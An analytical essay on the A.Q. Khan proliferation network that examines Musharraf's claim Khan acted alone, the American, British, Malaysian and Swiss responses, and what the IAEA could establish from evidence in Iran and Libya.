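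In this period KRL had complete control of its own money, administration and security, with no outside audit. Musharraf defended this on the grounds that Pakistan might not have got the bomb otherwise. The brigadier who ran security at KRL was paid by Khan and depended on him for promotion and for a job after retirement, so it was hard for him to search Khan's car. Officials noticed that Khan was spending "left and right", but they were buying on the black market themselves and needed him to do it for them. Khan sold knowledge, which was "not a plane-load", as Musharraf put it, and could be carried on a sheet of paper or in his head.

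He added that secrecy was no longer needed after the tests and that the National Command Authority had since taken control. "If something comes out now, then I am responsible," he said.

Benazir Bhutto's remarks about the ISI support much of this, as does KRL's resistance to auditors. Kampani had reported a few weeks earlier, before Khan confessed, that well-informed Pakistanis described the laboratories as only nominally answerable to the army. Musharraf also gave a reason for the laxity that does not depend on anyone having been stupid or corrupt. The state had deliberately built an organisation that could smuggle goods in without leaving a trail, and its director could use it to smuggle goods out.

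But explaining how Khan could have acted alone does not establish that he did. Musharraf went from the first claim to the second when he said, in the translation in Umrao's thread, that with so much autonomy "everything that has happened could have happened", and then that this was surely what had happened.

### How well the arguments hold up

Keeping the programme from the intelligence services would explain why the ISI missed the sales. On 1 February, however, officials had told Dawn that the affair was a "huge intelligence lapse" and that those charged with protecting the secrets had failed miserably. The two explanations conflict, because an agency cannot fail at a job its superiors forbade it to do. The ISI had also reported on Khan's contacts and finances, so it was not wholly shut out.

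The more serious problem is the list of people who knew about the programme. Musharraf used it to argue that "the army" was not involved, but the army chief was on it throughout, and a major general at headquarters joined it in the 1990s to deal with the laboratories. From October 1998 the army chief was Musharraf. He rightly distinguished knowing about the weapons programme from knowing about the exports. But if only three people knew what KRL was doing, the other two were the only officials who could have noticed what Khan was doing.

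The argument about the brigadier is sound but incomplete. A guard who owes his salary to the director will not stop him and may not report him, but he can still see what leaves the site, and the investigators evidently thought that some of KRL's security staff had seen something. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani nuclear scientist confesses to sharing secrets* reported that the suspects in custody included two former brigadiers and Khan's personal staff officer. Musharraf told the press conference that 11 people were in detention, three of them military men, and also that no military man was involved. The two statements are consistent only if he was not counting officers who worked for Khan.

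Khan's guards controlled the gate at Kahuta but not the roads, ports and airports beyond it. This matters because he sold more than drawings, though drawings were among the most valuable things he sold. Iran had also received thousands of parts, and Musharraf admitted at the same press conference that the contaminated centrifuges in Iran were of Pakistani design and that it was possible they "went from here itself".

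Two weeks later the Inspector General of Police in Malaysia published Tahir's account. Tahir described the two containers of used centrifuges for Iran. He also said Khan had told him that uranium hexafluoride was flown from Pakistan to Libya around 2001, and that centrifuges were flown there directly in 2001 or 2002. Diplomats also told the Los Angeles Times that some of Libya's centrifuges were used machines flown from Pakistan.

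The people who loaded those aircraft and cleared them for take-off need not have known what was in the crates, because KRL's legitimate cargo was also secret and nobody was supposed to ask. Newsline (2004) reported in its February issue that, by some accounts, Khan had told investigators that air force planes carried goods to Dubai. Even if true, this would show only that the air force helped, perhaps without knowing. The flights rule out Musharraf's picture of a man walking out with a piece of paper, and the lone-actor account now requires that many people handled heavy freight without asking questions.

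Tahir's dates are a problem for Musharraf, who had accepted responsibility for anything that happened under the new command. The command began work in February 2000, and Tahir dated both consignments after that. Khan retired in March 2001, so the centrifuges may have left Pakistan when he no longer ran KRL. Tahir was repeating what Khan had told him and could not remember which airline was used, so his dates may be off by a year or so, but the flights would predate the new command only if he was off by more than that.

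Musharraf's explanation for not investigating Khan's wealth is believable for the years before 1998. When a questioner asked why nobody had looked into Khan's houses and gifts, he asked in reply whether anyone would remove the man who was building the bomb "so that this programme becomes zero". Officials who made that choice knew that something was wrong and decided not to find out what. They may not have known about the exports, but they were not as innocent as Musharraf claimed. His explanation also doesn't cover the period after the tests, when by his own account Pakistan no longer had anything to hide. The 120-page corruption dossier on Khan, which the government shelved, dates from that period.

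### Greed, good faith and two generals

Musharraf said that Khan and his associates had acted only out of greed, and refused to explain what Khan meant by "good faith". At the briefing on 1 February, Musharraf's own officials had said both that Khan sold secrets for personal gain and that he did it not for money but to help other Muslim countries get the bomb, which would ease Western pressure on Pakistan. An official told The Christian Science Monitor that Khan had no clear reply when investigators objected that this second motive could not explain the sales to North Korea. Chaudhry Shujaat Hussain, a leading pro-government politician, had said the day before the press conference that no money was involved. Musharraf replied that Hussain had not yet seen the facts.

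Khan's motive bears on whether he acted alone. If he sold centrifuges to pay for houses, he had every reason to hide the sales from his superiors. If he wanted to relieve the pressure on Pakistan, his superiors shared that goal, and he might have expected them to approve or might already have asked them. The Iranians' briefcases of cash show that the money was real. But Khan could have taken a cut of sales that the state had approved as easily as of private ones, so evidence that he got rich does not settle who else knew.

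A Pakistani official close to the investigation said Khan had privately told his questioners that two former army chiefs, Generals Beg and Karamat, had authorised the sales, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan and its proliferator*. Beg called the allegations a "pack of lies". Musharraf said investigators had questioned both men and found no evidence against them. According to Newsline, the generals admitted negligence and a failure of intelligence.

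Khan had an obvious reason to accuse his superiors, because doing so could spread the blame or at least make a trial too awkward to hold. His accusation is therefore not much stronger evidence than the televised confession that contradicted it. It mainly shows that investigators had heard a version in which the army knew, while the public heard that Khan acted alone.

Some evidence also supports Musharraf. He wrote in his memoir that in November 2003 Pakistani intelligence intercepted a letter from Khan to friends in Iran, asking them to keep his name from the IAEA and to name dead people instead, as he was doing in Pakistan (Dawn summarised the passage). If the letter is genuine, Khan was deceiving his own government's investigators, which suggests he had something to hide from the state, although he might also have been protecting accomplices within it.

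### Critics in Pakistan

Many Pakistanis did not believe the official account. The columnist Ayaz Amir predicted that the world would say the proliferation could not have happened "without the knowledge or connivance of the top army brass". Farhatullah Babar of Benazir Bhutto's Pakistan Peoples' Party asked what the security and intelligence agencies had been doing if Khan had acted alone. The defence analyst Ayesha Siddiqa argued that since the army controlled the programme directly, its chiefs must have known of any transfers. Talat Masood, a retired lieutenant general, told Newsline that Beg "must have given the clearance" because he was in charge when Iran got the technology.

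Siddiqa and Masood based their argument on the army's control of the programme, which was itself in dispute. If KRL was as independent as Musharraf and Kampani's informants described, an army chief could have been its formal superior without knowing what it shipped. Babar's question is harder to answer because it applies whether or not the army was in control.

Bhutto said early in February that the people who had violated the policy were "now hiding behind the scientists". Later that month she told the BBC that the confession was a cover-up and that many people believed Musharraf himself was involved, according to Rediff's *A Q Khan's confession a cover up* (2004). She said her policy as prime minister had been not to export nuclear technology. She wanted to know whether a president or prime minister had changed it, whether the army had defied them, or whether the intelligence services had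 acted independently.

Bhutto offered no evidence against Musharraf, and she had her own reasons to blame the generals. She was an opposition leader in exile, and by Khan's account the sales to Iran had begun during her first term. But her question was better than asking whether "the government" knew, because power in Pakistan was divided among people who distrusted each other. A prime minister could be unaware of something an army chief had approved, and Musharraf's denial covered them all.

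### The refusal of documents and an outside inquiry

A Reuters correspondent at the press conference suggested that Pakistan might convince doubters by giving its evidence to the IAEA, allowing an independent investigation of the military's role, or accepting UN supervision of its weapons programme. "Negative to all the three of them", Musharraf answered. He said Pakistan was a sovereign country and would not hand over any documents, but IAEA officials were welcome to come and talk, and Pakistan would "tell them everything". Diplomats in Vienna said the agency had not asked to interview Khan because it knew Pakistan would refuse (China Daily).

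Two weeks later Musharraf told the Financial Times, "We are not hiding anything - what is the need of any inspection?", as Dawn's *Musharraf rejects N-site inspection* (2004) reported.

An innocent government could reasonably have refused to open its weapons programme. Records of what KRL sold would also show what it could make and which smugglers had supplied it, and Pakistan had signed no treaty obliging it to disclose this. Musharraf also complained, with some justification, that nobody was asking the same of the European countries whose citizens belonged to the network.

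This defence doesn't justify refusing the independent investigation, which some Pakistani politicians had also asked for. Pakistani judges with security clearance could have read the file in private without showing any of it to foreigners. Musharraf said the evidence was all in documents that nobody could deny. If so, he could have used them to clear the army, but he would not let anyone outside the government see them.

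### The price of an admission

Musharraf said at the press conference that if Pakistanis persuaded the world that their government or army was involved, he thought the UN Security Council would impose sanctions. Other countries would then press Pakistan to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions, and to "roll back", meaning give up its bomb. After that they would declare Pakistan a rogue state, and finally its vital interests would be in physical danger.

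He may have exaggerated, since China or the United States could have vetoed any sanctions and each had reasons to protect him. But he described enormous losses and asked journalists to behave as though those losses were certain. He asked whether, even supposing the government and army had taken part, it would serve the nation "to shout about it from the roof-top." In the translation in Umrao's thread, he says more bluntly, "Even if it is truthful, don't write it."

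He was saying, in effect, that he would have denied the army's involvement either way, because a denial protected Pakistan from sanctions whether or not the army was guilty. The denial might therefore be true, but nobody could learn from it whether the army was involved.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much weight the denial and the refusals carry as evidence. Suppose an observer thought before the press conference that official involvement was as likely as not. If an innocent government and a guilty one would both certainly deny it, the denial leaves the probability at 50 per cent. If a guilty government would always refuse to hand over documents, and an innocent one with a secret bomb would refuse four times in five, the refusal raises the probability to about 56 per cent (1 divided by 1.8). An innocent government would have had less to fear from a private inquiry by its own judges.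 If it would refuse one half the time, that refusal alone would raise the probability from 50 to 67 per cent, though an innocent army might still have dreaded an inquiry into its negligence.

Pakistan's partial admission was more informative than its denial, because it was embarrassing to admit that the head of KRL had sold centrifuges, and the government had resisted doing so for years. Its admissions about Iran and Libya covered only what inspectors were about to establish anyway. Its admission about North Korea went beyond anything the IAEA could show, although American officials had complained about that trade since 1998. Musharraf conceded nothing about what the army knew, and no foreign government had produced public proof of that.

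## How the United States and other governments treated the claim

Musharraf claimed that nobody in the government or army had known what Khan was selling. He would not show his documents to outsiders, so other governments could have tested the claim only by pressing him. The United States had the most influence over him, and used it mainly to get the network closed. It left Pakistan to find out who else, if anyone, was responsible.

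### The American line in February 2004

On the day of the pardon, reporters asked Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, about little else. Boucher repeatedly called the smugglers a "private network" and said that Pakistan should decide how to punish its own people. When a reporter asked whether other smugglers might now expect to apologize and go free, he said he did not think the pardon was "a precedent for anything else". The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, published the transcript together with Khan's apology.

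One reporter asked whether Washington expected Pakistan's investigators to find out who in the government, including Musharraf, had known of the sales. Boucher said he would expect them to look at that, but he did not say whether Washington would be satisfied if they didn't. Another reporter objected that the investigators might be involved, and Boucher replied that such questions "have to be answered on the ground". He also said that American sanctions would depend on the investigation's findings, which meant Washington was asking Pakistan's government to establish facts that could bring sanctions on itself.

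After telephoning Musharraf that weekend, Powell told reporters that the network had to be "pulled up by its roots" and that the pardon was conditional, according to The Washington Times (2004). Pakistan's foreign ministry confirmed that the pardon covered only the charges made so far. Powell still treated the inquiry as Pakistan's internal affair.

Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, gave the fullest American account on 11 February. He named Khan as the network's director and said that Khan had lived lavishly on its profits while drawing a modest government salary, and that the network had sold "nuclear designs stolen from the Pakistani Government". This account portrayed Pakistan as the victim of a theft, six days after the State Department had said that the investigation was unfinished. Bush also made seven proposals against the spread of nuclear weapons, including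 a call for every state to make such trade a crime, but none dealt with a government whose own laboratory had made the sales.

### Why Washington did not press

American troops had been fighting al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan since 2001 and needed Pakistan's help across the border. Cronin, Kronstadt and Squassoni (2005), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*, a study for Congress, call this need the administration's main justification for largely setting aside its worries about Pakistan's nuclear exports. Washington had made a similar choice in the 1980s, when it sent aid through Pakistan to Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. Pakistan received about $600 million a year that decade while developing its bomb.

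Officials also feared what might follow Musharraf. One told Sanger that the administration had not ignored the evidence about Khan but had decided "not to trumpet it", for fear of destabilising Musharraf and bringing an extreme Islamic government with nuclear weapons to power. Musharraf was in real danger of assassination, and there was evidence that junior air force personnel had colluded in more than one attempt on his life. Public anger was a smaller risk. Cronin and colleagues cite a March 2004 survey in which 86 per cent of Pakistanis viewed him favourably, although his rating might have been lower if he had put Khan on trial.

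The best argument for restraint was that Pakistan would tell the Americans more if they did not humiliate it. George Perkovich, a Pakistan specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the policy to Sanger as "Machiavelli with a purpose". He thought it worthwhile if Pakistan was secretly giving enough help to map the whole network and break it up. He also warned that Pakistan might give just enough help to keep American money coming.

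Sanger noted the risk that other governments would conclude that a sufficiently valuable ally could ignore the nuclear rules. Michael Krepon, then president of the Henry L. Stimson Center, a security research institute, warned that a state might regard swapping nuclear technology to improve its own arsenal as defence rather than proliferation. Pakistan's suspected trade of centrifuges for North Korean missiles would fit that description.

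A reporter at Boucher's briefing pointed out that Washington had imposed sanctions immediately when India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998. Pakistan's government had tested openly and broken no treaty it had signed. The Khan network's sales supplied nuclear technology to governments hostile to the United States, yet Pakistan faced no comparable penalty for them. Part of the difference is that Washington needed Pakistan far more after 2001. But a government can deny a sale much more easily than a nuclear test, so others could reasonably infer that secrecy had helped Pakistan too.

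### What Pakistan gave and what it withheld

Pakistan questioned Khan and his colleagues, kept him under house arrest and passed on some of what he said, but it refused to let American officials or the IAEA question him. On the day Khan was pardoned, Foreign Minister Khurshid Kasuri said that Pakistan would help the IAEA investigate Iran but would not let the agency "come and peep into our program". In March 2005 he said that Pakistan would send some old centrifuge parts abroad so that the agency could compare them with the contaminated parts in Iran, but that the parts would stay in Pakistani custody. Inspectors could learn from this help what Iran had bought, but not whether a Pakistani general had known of the sale.

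Officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether the United States had asked to see Khan. Cronin and colleagues report that American officials claimed they had neither requested access nor thought it necessary, but also that the administration had largely acquiesced in Pakistan's refusal. In 2009, Arms Control Today's *Abdul Qadeer Khan Freed From House Arrest* described continued American efforts to question him, which Pakistan still rebuffed.

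Musharraf later defended the refusal in an interview with The Washington Times (2010), saying that Pakistan had interrogated Khan and given the Americans the results. He said that asking for more implied either that Pakistanis could not conduct an interrogation or that they were bluffing, and he called both suggestions insulting. But outsiders had good reason to want to question Khan directly, because Pakistani interrogators could choose which answers to pass on, and Khan could hardly accuse army chiefs freely while the army was holding him.

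In the same interview, Musharraf said the "massive network" that obtained Pakistan's own nuclear technology had belonged to the government and its intelligence services. He acknowledged that Khan might have had a separate network for his exports. But many of the same middlemen handled both Pakistan's purchases and Khan's exports, so Boucher's phrase "private network" obscured the state's role in building much of that network.

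### Aid, aircraft and Congress

In June 2004, four months after the confession, Bush designated Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that gives a country easier access to American military equipment. In November the Defense Department told Congress that it might sell Pakistan maritime patrol aircraft and 2,000 anti-tank missiles. These were on top of a five-year aid package worth $3 billion. Congress funded the first instalment without tying it to any particular step against Khan's network, though it asked for more reporting on the subject.

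Some members of Congress wanted tougher terms. A Senate bill introduced in January 2005, S. 12, would have barred aid unless the president certified that none of it would reach anyone undermining American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A House bill that April, H.R. 1553, would have gone further by halting military aid and arms sales until Pakistan gave unrestricted access to Khan and complied fully with the IAEA's requests. Congress had not acted on the House bill by mid-2005, according to Cronin and colleagues.

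The Bush administration announced on 25 March 2005 that Pakistan could buy F-16 fighters, which could also carry its nuclear weapons. Pakistan had only just agreed to let the IAEA examine its centrifuge parts. When a reporter asked about the timing, an official would not discuss the diplomacy but praised Pakistan's "good cooperation" over Khan. Cronin and colleagues could not establish whether the two decisions were linked. If they were, Pakistan won the right to buy the fighters in exchange for evidence about Iran, and Washington gave up one of its best means of pressing for access to Khan himself.

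Cronin and colleagues also explain why conditions on aid might have failed. As long as Pakistan believed that the Americans needed it more than it needed them, Musharraf could have answered a demand for Khan by doing less against al-Qaeda. Cronin and colleagues thought that Musharraf's weaknesses at home might still have given Washington a stronger bargaining position, especially in secret talks. The administration did press in private, but it kept approving aid and weapons when withholding them would have strengthened its demands.

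### What officials said and what they believed

The US administration said publicly that it had no evidence that Pakistan's "top officials" were complicit in Khan's sales or had approved them, a position that Cronin and colleagues trace to testimony by Under Secretary of State John Bolton in March 2004. That December, Powell indicated that the administration accepted Musharraf's word that he had known nothing. Cronin and colleagues considered Powell's answer carefully worded.

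These statements were narrower than Pakistan's claim. Bolton's did not rule out help from brigadiers and air force officers, and Powell's covered only Musharraf. Most experts thought that Khan must have had substantial help from parts of the military and the nuclear establishment. Sanger reported in February 2004 that few of Bush's aides believed Khan had operated alone. That view did not contradict Bolton's statement, because suspecting that Khan had military help is different from having proof against an army chief. But the aides let the public take Bolton's narrow statement as support for Pakistan's much broader one.

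Officials also softened what they said about the outcome. In a presidential debate in September 2004, Bush claimed that the Khan network had been "brought to justice". Condoleezza Rice, then his national security adviser, defended the claim, arguing that Khan was out of the business he loved and that national humiliation was a form of justice. In October, American officials told the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, about arrests in South Africa, Germany, Malaysia and the Netherlands but said that nobody in Pakistan had been charged, according to Pan and Fly's *Efforts to Turn Libya and Dismantle the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Proliferation Network* (2009). Cronin and colleagues say that Pakistan had formally charged seven people that February. Whatever Pakistan did in February had evidently not led to prosecutions that the American government recognised.

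Bush made the clearest private statement when he told Vladimir Putin in the Oval Office on 16 September 2005 that he kept reminding Musharraf that the Americans wanted to know what Khan and his associates had said. "Either he's getting nothing or he's not being forthcoming," Bush added, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2005). Putin had just remarked that cooperation between Iran and Pakistan still existed, and Bush replied that he had raised his worries about transfers with Musharraf. The record became public twenty years later, after the National Security Archive (2025) sued to obtain it. The library that holds Bush's papers had estimated a wait of about 12 years.

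Bush was complaining about missing information, and he did not say whether he thought Musharraf had known of the sales. But his remark is a fair test of Perkovich's argument that restraint was worth it if Pakistan was secretly telling the Americans enough. Nineteen months after Perkovich made that argument, Bush, speaking in private, thought Pakistan was not telling them enough.

### The sanctions of January 2009

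The United States sanctioned Khan on 12 January 2009, eight days before Bush left office. The State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) announced sanctions on 13 people and three private companies, including Khan, his former colleague Muhammad Farooq, the Dubai middleman Tahir, and European and Turkish suppliers. The sanctions barred them from American government contracts and export credit, and froze the American assets of most of them.

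The department attributed the five-year delay to the size of the case and the need to wait for investigations and prosecutions abroad. The administration often used sanctions, imposing nearly 300 over unconventional weapons and missiles in eight years, according to Arms Control Today's *Bush Imposes Final Proliferation Sanctions*. In March 2003, Powell had warned Musharraf that sanctions on Khan's old laboratory, KRL, were imminent. This time KRL was not on the list, and officials had instructions not to discuss why.

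The U.S. State Department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009), a cable to American embassies, told diplomats how to answer if asked whether Pakistan's government had been involved in the network or had at least known about it. They were to say that Pakistan had denied any connection and that Washington had "no information to refute this". They were also to say that the United States did not need direct access to Khan. These answers are weak support for Pakistan's denial, because Washington had never been able to question the man most likely to refute it.

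A second cable, the U.S. State Department's *Pre-Notification of Sanctions* (2009), went only to the embassy in Islamabad. It instructed diplomats to tell Pakistan that the United States had examined Khan's transfer of bomb designs to Libya and concluded that the Pakistani government was not involved. They were also to say that if evidence of its involvement appeared later, Pakistan could face "much more severe penalties" than the individuals had.

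Diplomats were to deliver this message to Pakistan itself, so it may not have matched what American analysts privately thought. Its conclusion covered only the bomb designs, not the centrifuges, a limit that came from sanctions law. After the September 2001 attacks, Bush had waived the nuclear sanctions on Pakistan. The waiver would end, and all the nuclear sanctions of the 1990s would return, if Pakistan gave a country without nuclear weapons important design information that it *knew* was meant for a bomb.

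Musharraf's fear of sanctions therefore had some basis in American law, whatever the Security Council might have done. The law also gave American officials a reason not to investigate too closely. They could leave the state alone while they had only suspicions, but if they had found proof that it knew, they would have had to cut off an ally in the middle of a war or explain to Congress why they had not.

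### Khan's release

American diplomats objected when Pakistan moved to free Khan. In April 2008 they raised their concerns with Musharraf, with Asif Ali Zardari, whose party had just come to power, and with General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the nuclear secretariat. According to the U.S. Embassy in Islamabad's *Pakistani Leaders Deny Intent to Release A.Q. Khan*, Kidwai replied that Khan had been pardoned and was complying with house arrest voluntarily. The Express Tribune's *Zardari would have handed over AQ Khan if 'he had his way'* (2011), citing the same cable, reported that Zardari said he would hand Khan to the IAEA if he had his way. Zardari became president in September 2008 but did not hand Khan over.

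On 6 February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared Khan a free citizen, subject to undisclosed security measures. Senior Americans met Pakistan's new foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, in Munich. According to *Steinberg report from Munich* (Sullivan, 2018), an email to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton from one of her aides, the Americans were "very stern and direct", and Qureshi said the ruling had surprised his government.

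The Pakistani government may not have been as surprised as Qureshi claimed. Its interior secretary handed the American ambassador the secret terms of Khan's release on 7 February and argued that the ruling gave the government legal cover, because the earlier house arrest had been extrajudicial, according to the U.S. Embassy in Islamabad's *Interior Secretary Provides Terms of A.Q. Khan's Modified Detention*.

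Foreign Policy In Focus' *Pakistan Proliferation and US Priorities* dismissed the American protest as "formal handwringing" and complained that the White House had not raised the matter directly with Pakistan's leaders. The complaint is a little unfair, given the meeting in Munich. Five years after Khan's confession, Americans were still asking to interview him, and Howard Berman, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, said that members would take the refusal of access into account when they reviewed aid.

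### India, Britain and Malaysia

Indian commentators rejected the official account at once. The Times of India called the pardon a "grand charade", and many Indians disliked Washington's description of Khan's sales as an internal Pakistani matter. The commentators may have been right, but their disbelief is weak evidence, because India had more to gain than any other country from seeing Pakistan's army blamed. India also objected strongly to the American arms sales to Pakistan that followed, and Washington responded partly by offering to let American manufacturers compete to supply India with fighters as well.

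Britain had helped to expose the network. Bush said that American and British intelligence officers had spent years following Khan's associates, recording their conversations and penetrating their operations. The two governments then confronted Libya with the evidence from the BBC China. When Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair both praised its leaders. The two governments were rewarding one of the network's customers for confessing, and Boucher called Libya a model for others. A reporter reminded him that Musharraf had just criticised Libya and Iran for exposing Pakistan's part.

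Malaysia was also protecting its reputation, but it published much more than Pakistan did. It admitted that a local company had made centrifuge parts for Libya, and according to Boucher it sought the IAEA's help. Its police then published what Tahir had told them, including details of the flights from Pakistan. Malaysia could be this open because the factory was private and the most damaging details concerned other countries. Even so, foreigners could check the police account against shipping papers and other suspects' testimony, and they had nothing comparable from Pakistan. Malaysia was less willing to give access to Tahir himself, and by the end of 2004 the Americans had reportedly not been able to question him either.

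### The Swiss files

Switzerland destroyed evidence it had seized from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, Swiss engineers who had worked for Khan. On 14 November 2007 the cabinet ordered the destruction of everything seized in the criminal investigation, including papers and computer files, according to *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. President Pascal Couchepin told the public only in May 2008. Crail reported in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the files included digital copies of an advanced bomb design believed to come from Pakistan.

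The Swiss cabinet said it had wanted to keep the plans out of the wrong hands. Couchepin also argued that Switzerland was not allowed to keep them, according to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*. This reasoning is sound for a bomb design but weak for everything else that was destroyed.

The political chronicler Hans Hirter recorded another explanation already circulating, that the Tinners had worked with the CIA, which wanted the files destroyed to protect its informants. A critic told the journalist Carole Wälti that the justice minister had made the request to the cabinet soon after a trip to Washington. In January 2009 Urs Tinner said on Swiss television that he had helped the CIA against the network. The parliamentary report, published the same day, supported his account and the suspicion that the Swiss had acted under American pressure, according to Arms Control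 Today. None of the Tinners was on the American sanctions list that month, and American diplomats had instructions not to comment on why.

The committee also found that the United States had offered to take charge of the files, and concluded that the cabinet should have accepted the offer and separated the bomb plans from the rest. American intelligence and the IAEA had already seen the material, so losing it mainly hurt the Swiss prosecutors, the Tinners' lawyers and anyone who might later have read the files in court.

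The Tinners worked outside Pakistan, so their papers were unlikely to show what the army chiefs knew. But the files might have helped show how a Pakistani bomb design got into the network. This mattered because the American decision not to sanction Pakistan rested on the premise that its government had no part in passing such designs to Libya. Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, a cabinet minister, said that the investigators' own files had survived. In December 2008 the federal prosecutor's office also found copies of some of the destroyed papers attached to a police report in its archive, and the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation counted 39 binders.

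## What the IAEA could and could not establish

The fullest published evidence on the network comes from the IAEA, whose inspectors could enter the customers' buildings, question their scientists and read many of their papers. Iran and Libya had both signed safeguards agreements. From late 2003 both also acted as if bound by an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. Iran stopped following the protocol in February 2006. Libya went beyond its agreements and opened whatever sites and records the agency asked for, although it said many of its papers had been lost.

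Pakistan had made no such commitment about KRL. In March 2004 the agency's Board of Governors, the member governments that oversee its work, urged all other countries to help the agency resolve open questions about Libya, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). The board could not require Pakistan to help, so anything Pakistan sent the agency was voluntary.

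The IAEA was also trying to answer a narrower question than Musharraf's critics were. Its inspectors traced centrifuges back to their source to check what Iran and Libya had declared. In September 2005, the agency noted that even in Iran it had limited legal authority to investigate possible weapons work that had no link to nuclear material. What a Pakistani general knew about a sale was even further outside its mandate.

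### Uranium particles

When uranium hexafluoride escapes from a centrifuge, it reacts with moisture in the air and leaves microscopic particles, which can cling to a surface for years, even when the surface is moved. Inspectors wipe the surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the share of uranium-235 in individual particles. This shows what kind of uranium has touched the surface.

Inspectors took swipe samples wherever Iran said it had made, used or stored centrifuge parts. They found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. Iran still blamed contamination on imported parts and said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent. If Iran's account was false, it had probably hidden either an enrichment programme or a stock of enriched uranium. To check the account, the agency needed parts from the same supplier for comparison.

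The IAEA already had the same problem in Libya, where some of the older centrifuge parts were also contaminated. A second IAEA report on Libya, from August 2004, says that the country where most of those parts had probably originated took its own samples at the suspected supplier and gave the agency the data. The agency did not name the country, which was almost certainly Pakistan. The agency replied that it could finish the investigation only by taking its own swipe samples at the places where the contamination might have started.

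Pakistan instead sent centrifuge components, which reached the agency on 21 May 2005. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, finished analysing swipe samples from them early that August. The IAEA reported that the results "tend, on balance, to support" Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium particles came from abroad. It could not reach a firm conclusion about the other particles, particularly the low-enriched ones.

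The agency's report that September identified the source of the parts only as "another Member State". In his *Introductory Statement* to the Board of Governors, ElBaradei (2005) credited "the active cooperation of Pakistan", and the agency's 2008 report on Libya also names Pakistan. ElBaradei had reason to be gracious, because he depended on Pakistan's goodwill for anything more.

Pakistan chose which parts to send, but it had little motive to fake a match, because a match tied KRL more closely to Iran's programme. Faking one would also have required parts carrying the same kinds of particles that inspectors had found in Iran. Pakistan's choice of parts matters more for the particles that did not match, because those could have come from Pakistani machines that the agency never saw.

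Two other tests gave mixed results. Inspectors took swipe samples at a site abroad where, according to Iran, the network had stored parts in the mid-1990s, and IAEA analysts found no nuclear material in them. This was only weak evidence against Iran's account, because the site had since changed hands and been renovated, and the parts had mostly stayed in their packing. In December 2005 the agency also sampled a centrifuge that another country had received from the network. The IAEA reported in February 2006 that the results again favoured Iran's account, though it still could not explain some of the highly enriched particles or the low-enriched ones.

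Musharraf had conceded in February 2004 that the contaminated machines might have come from Pakistan, and the tests made this likely. The tests could not show how the machines had left the country, because a part that Khan stole would carry the same particles as one that an army chief had agreed to sell.

### The handwritten offer

The handwritten 1987 offer, which Iran showed to inspectors in January 2005, included centrifuges, vacuum and electrical equipment, a water treatment plant, a complete workshop, and equipment for "uranium re-conversion and casting". Re-conversion turns enriched gas back into metal, and casting shapes the metal. A country that wanted a bomb would need both steps after enrichment. Iran said it had not asked for this equipment and had never received it.

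The agency spent almost three years trying to establish what the page was. At first Iran refused to give it a copy, and said that no minutes, reports or notebooks about the offer survived. But in autumn 2005 Iran presented many technical papers connected with the offer, including detailed P-1 drawings and a layout for a hall of 2,000 centrifuges. According to the IAEA, many of these dated from the late 1970s and the early to mid-1980s. The sellers can't have drawn up papers that old for an Iranian customer in 1987, so they must have taken them from the files of an existing programme.

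Iran finally handed over a copy of the offer in October 2007. Inspectors found signs that it did date from 1987, but in November the IAEA reported that it had still not identified the author.

Iran's documents sometimes contradicted what its officials said. Iran had said that its representatives first met the middlemen about the second purchase in October 1994, but shipping documents showed deliveries starting in January of that year. Iran then checked one official's passport and reported two earlier trips, in August and December 1993. When inspectors saw the passport, its stamps appeared to confirm the trips. The agency could make such checks only where a government would show it the documents.

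### The uranium-metal document

The papers Iran showed the IAEA in 2005 included a 15-page document on how to turn uranium hexafluoride into metal and to cast and machine the metal into hemispheres, the shape used for the core of a bomb. The document gave no dimensions, so nobody could have made a working part from it alone. The IAEA still called its presence in Iran "a matter of concern". Iran said the network had supplied it without being asked. Iran let inspectors reread and seal the document in January 2006, but did not give them a copy until November 2007.

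ElBaradei told the board in a later statement that this document was the agency's only information on the actual design or manufacture of nuclear weapon components by Iran. It therefore mattered whether Iran had asked for the document, and Pakistan might know. The IAEA shared it with Pakistan, which the agency called "the purported country of origin", and asked for more information. On 22 February 2008 the agency was still waiting for Pakistan to explain how the document had been delivered. In May it reported that an identical document existed in Pakistan, but did not explain how Iran had got its copy.

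The journalist Gareth Porter argued in *IRAN: Did IAEA Revive Uranium Paper Issue Under Pressure?* (2008) that the agency had reopened a settled matter to please the United States and its allies. He relied partly on *The Nuclear Jihadist*, by Douglas Frantz and Catherine Collins, who had obtained an account of the 1987 sale that the middleman Tahir gave the agency in February 2005. They wrote that Khan's salesmen had added the uranium document after agreeing a price, to make the deal more attractive. A source close to the agency also told Porter that inspectors came across the document in a box of old files, from which it "literally fell out". A government using it in a secret bomb project would probably not have left it there.

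Porter's evidence supports Iran's claim that it had not asked for the metal document. But he was wrong that the agency had settled the matter in November 2007. The agency's finding that month covered Iran's purchase of centrifuge technology, and in the same report it was still asking Pakistan about the document. The Christian Science Monitor's *Questions persist on Iran's nuclear plans* quotes Sharon Squassoni of the Carnegie Endowment, who objected that Iran should have disclosed the document immediately. Tahir could explain why the salesmen gave the document away but probably not how it had left Pakistan.

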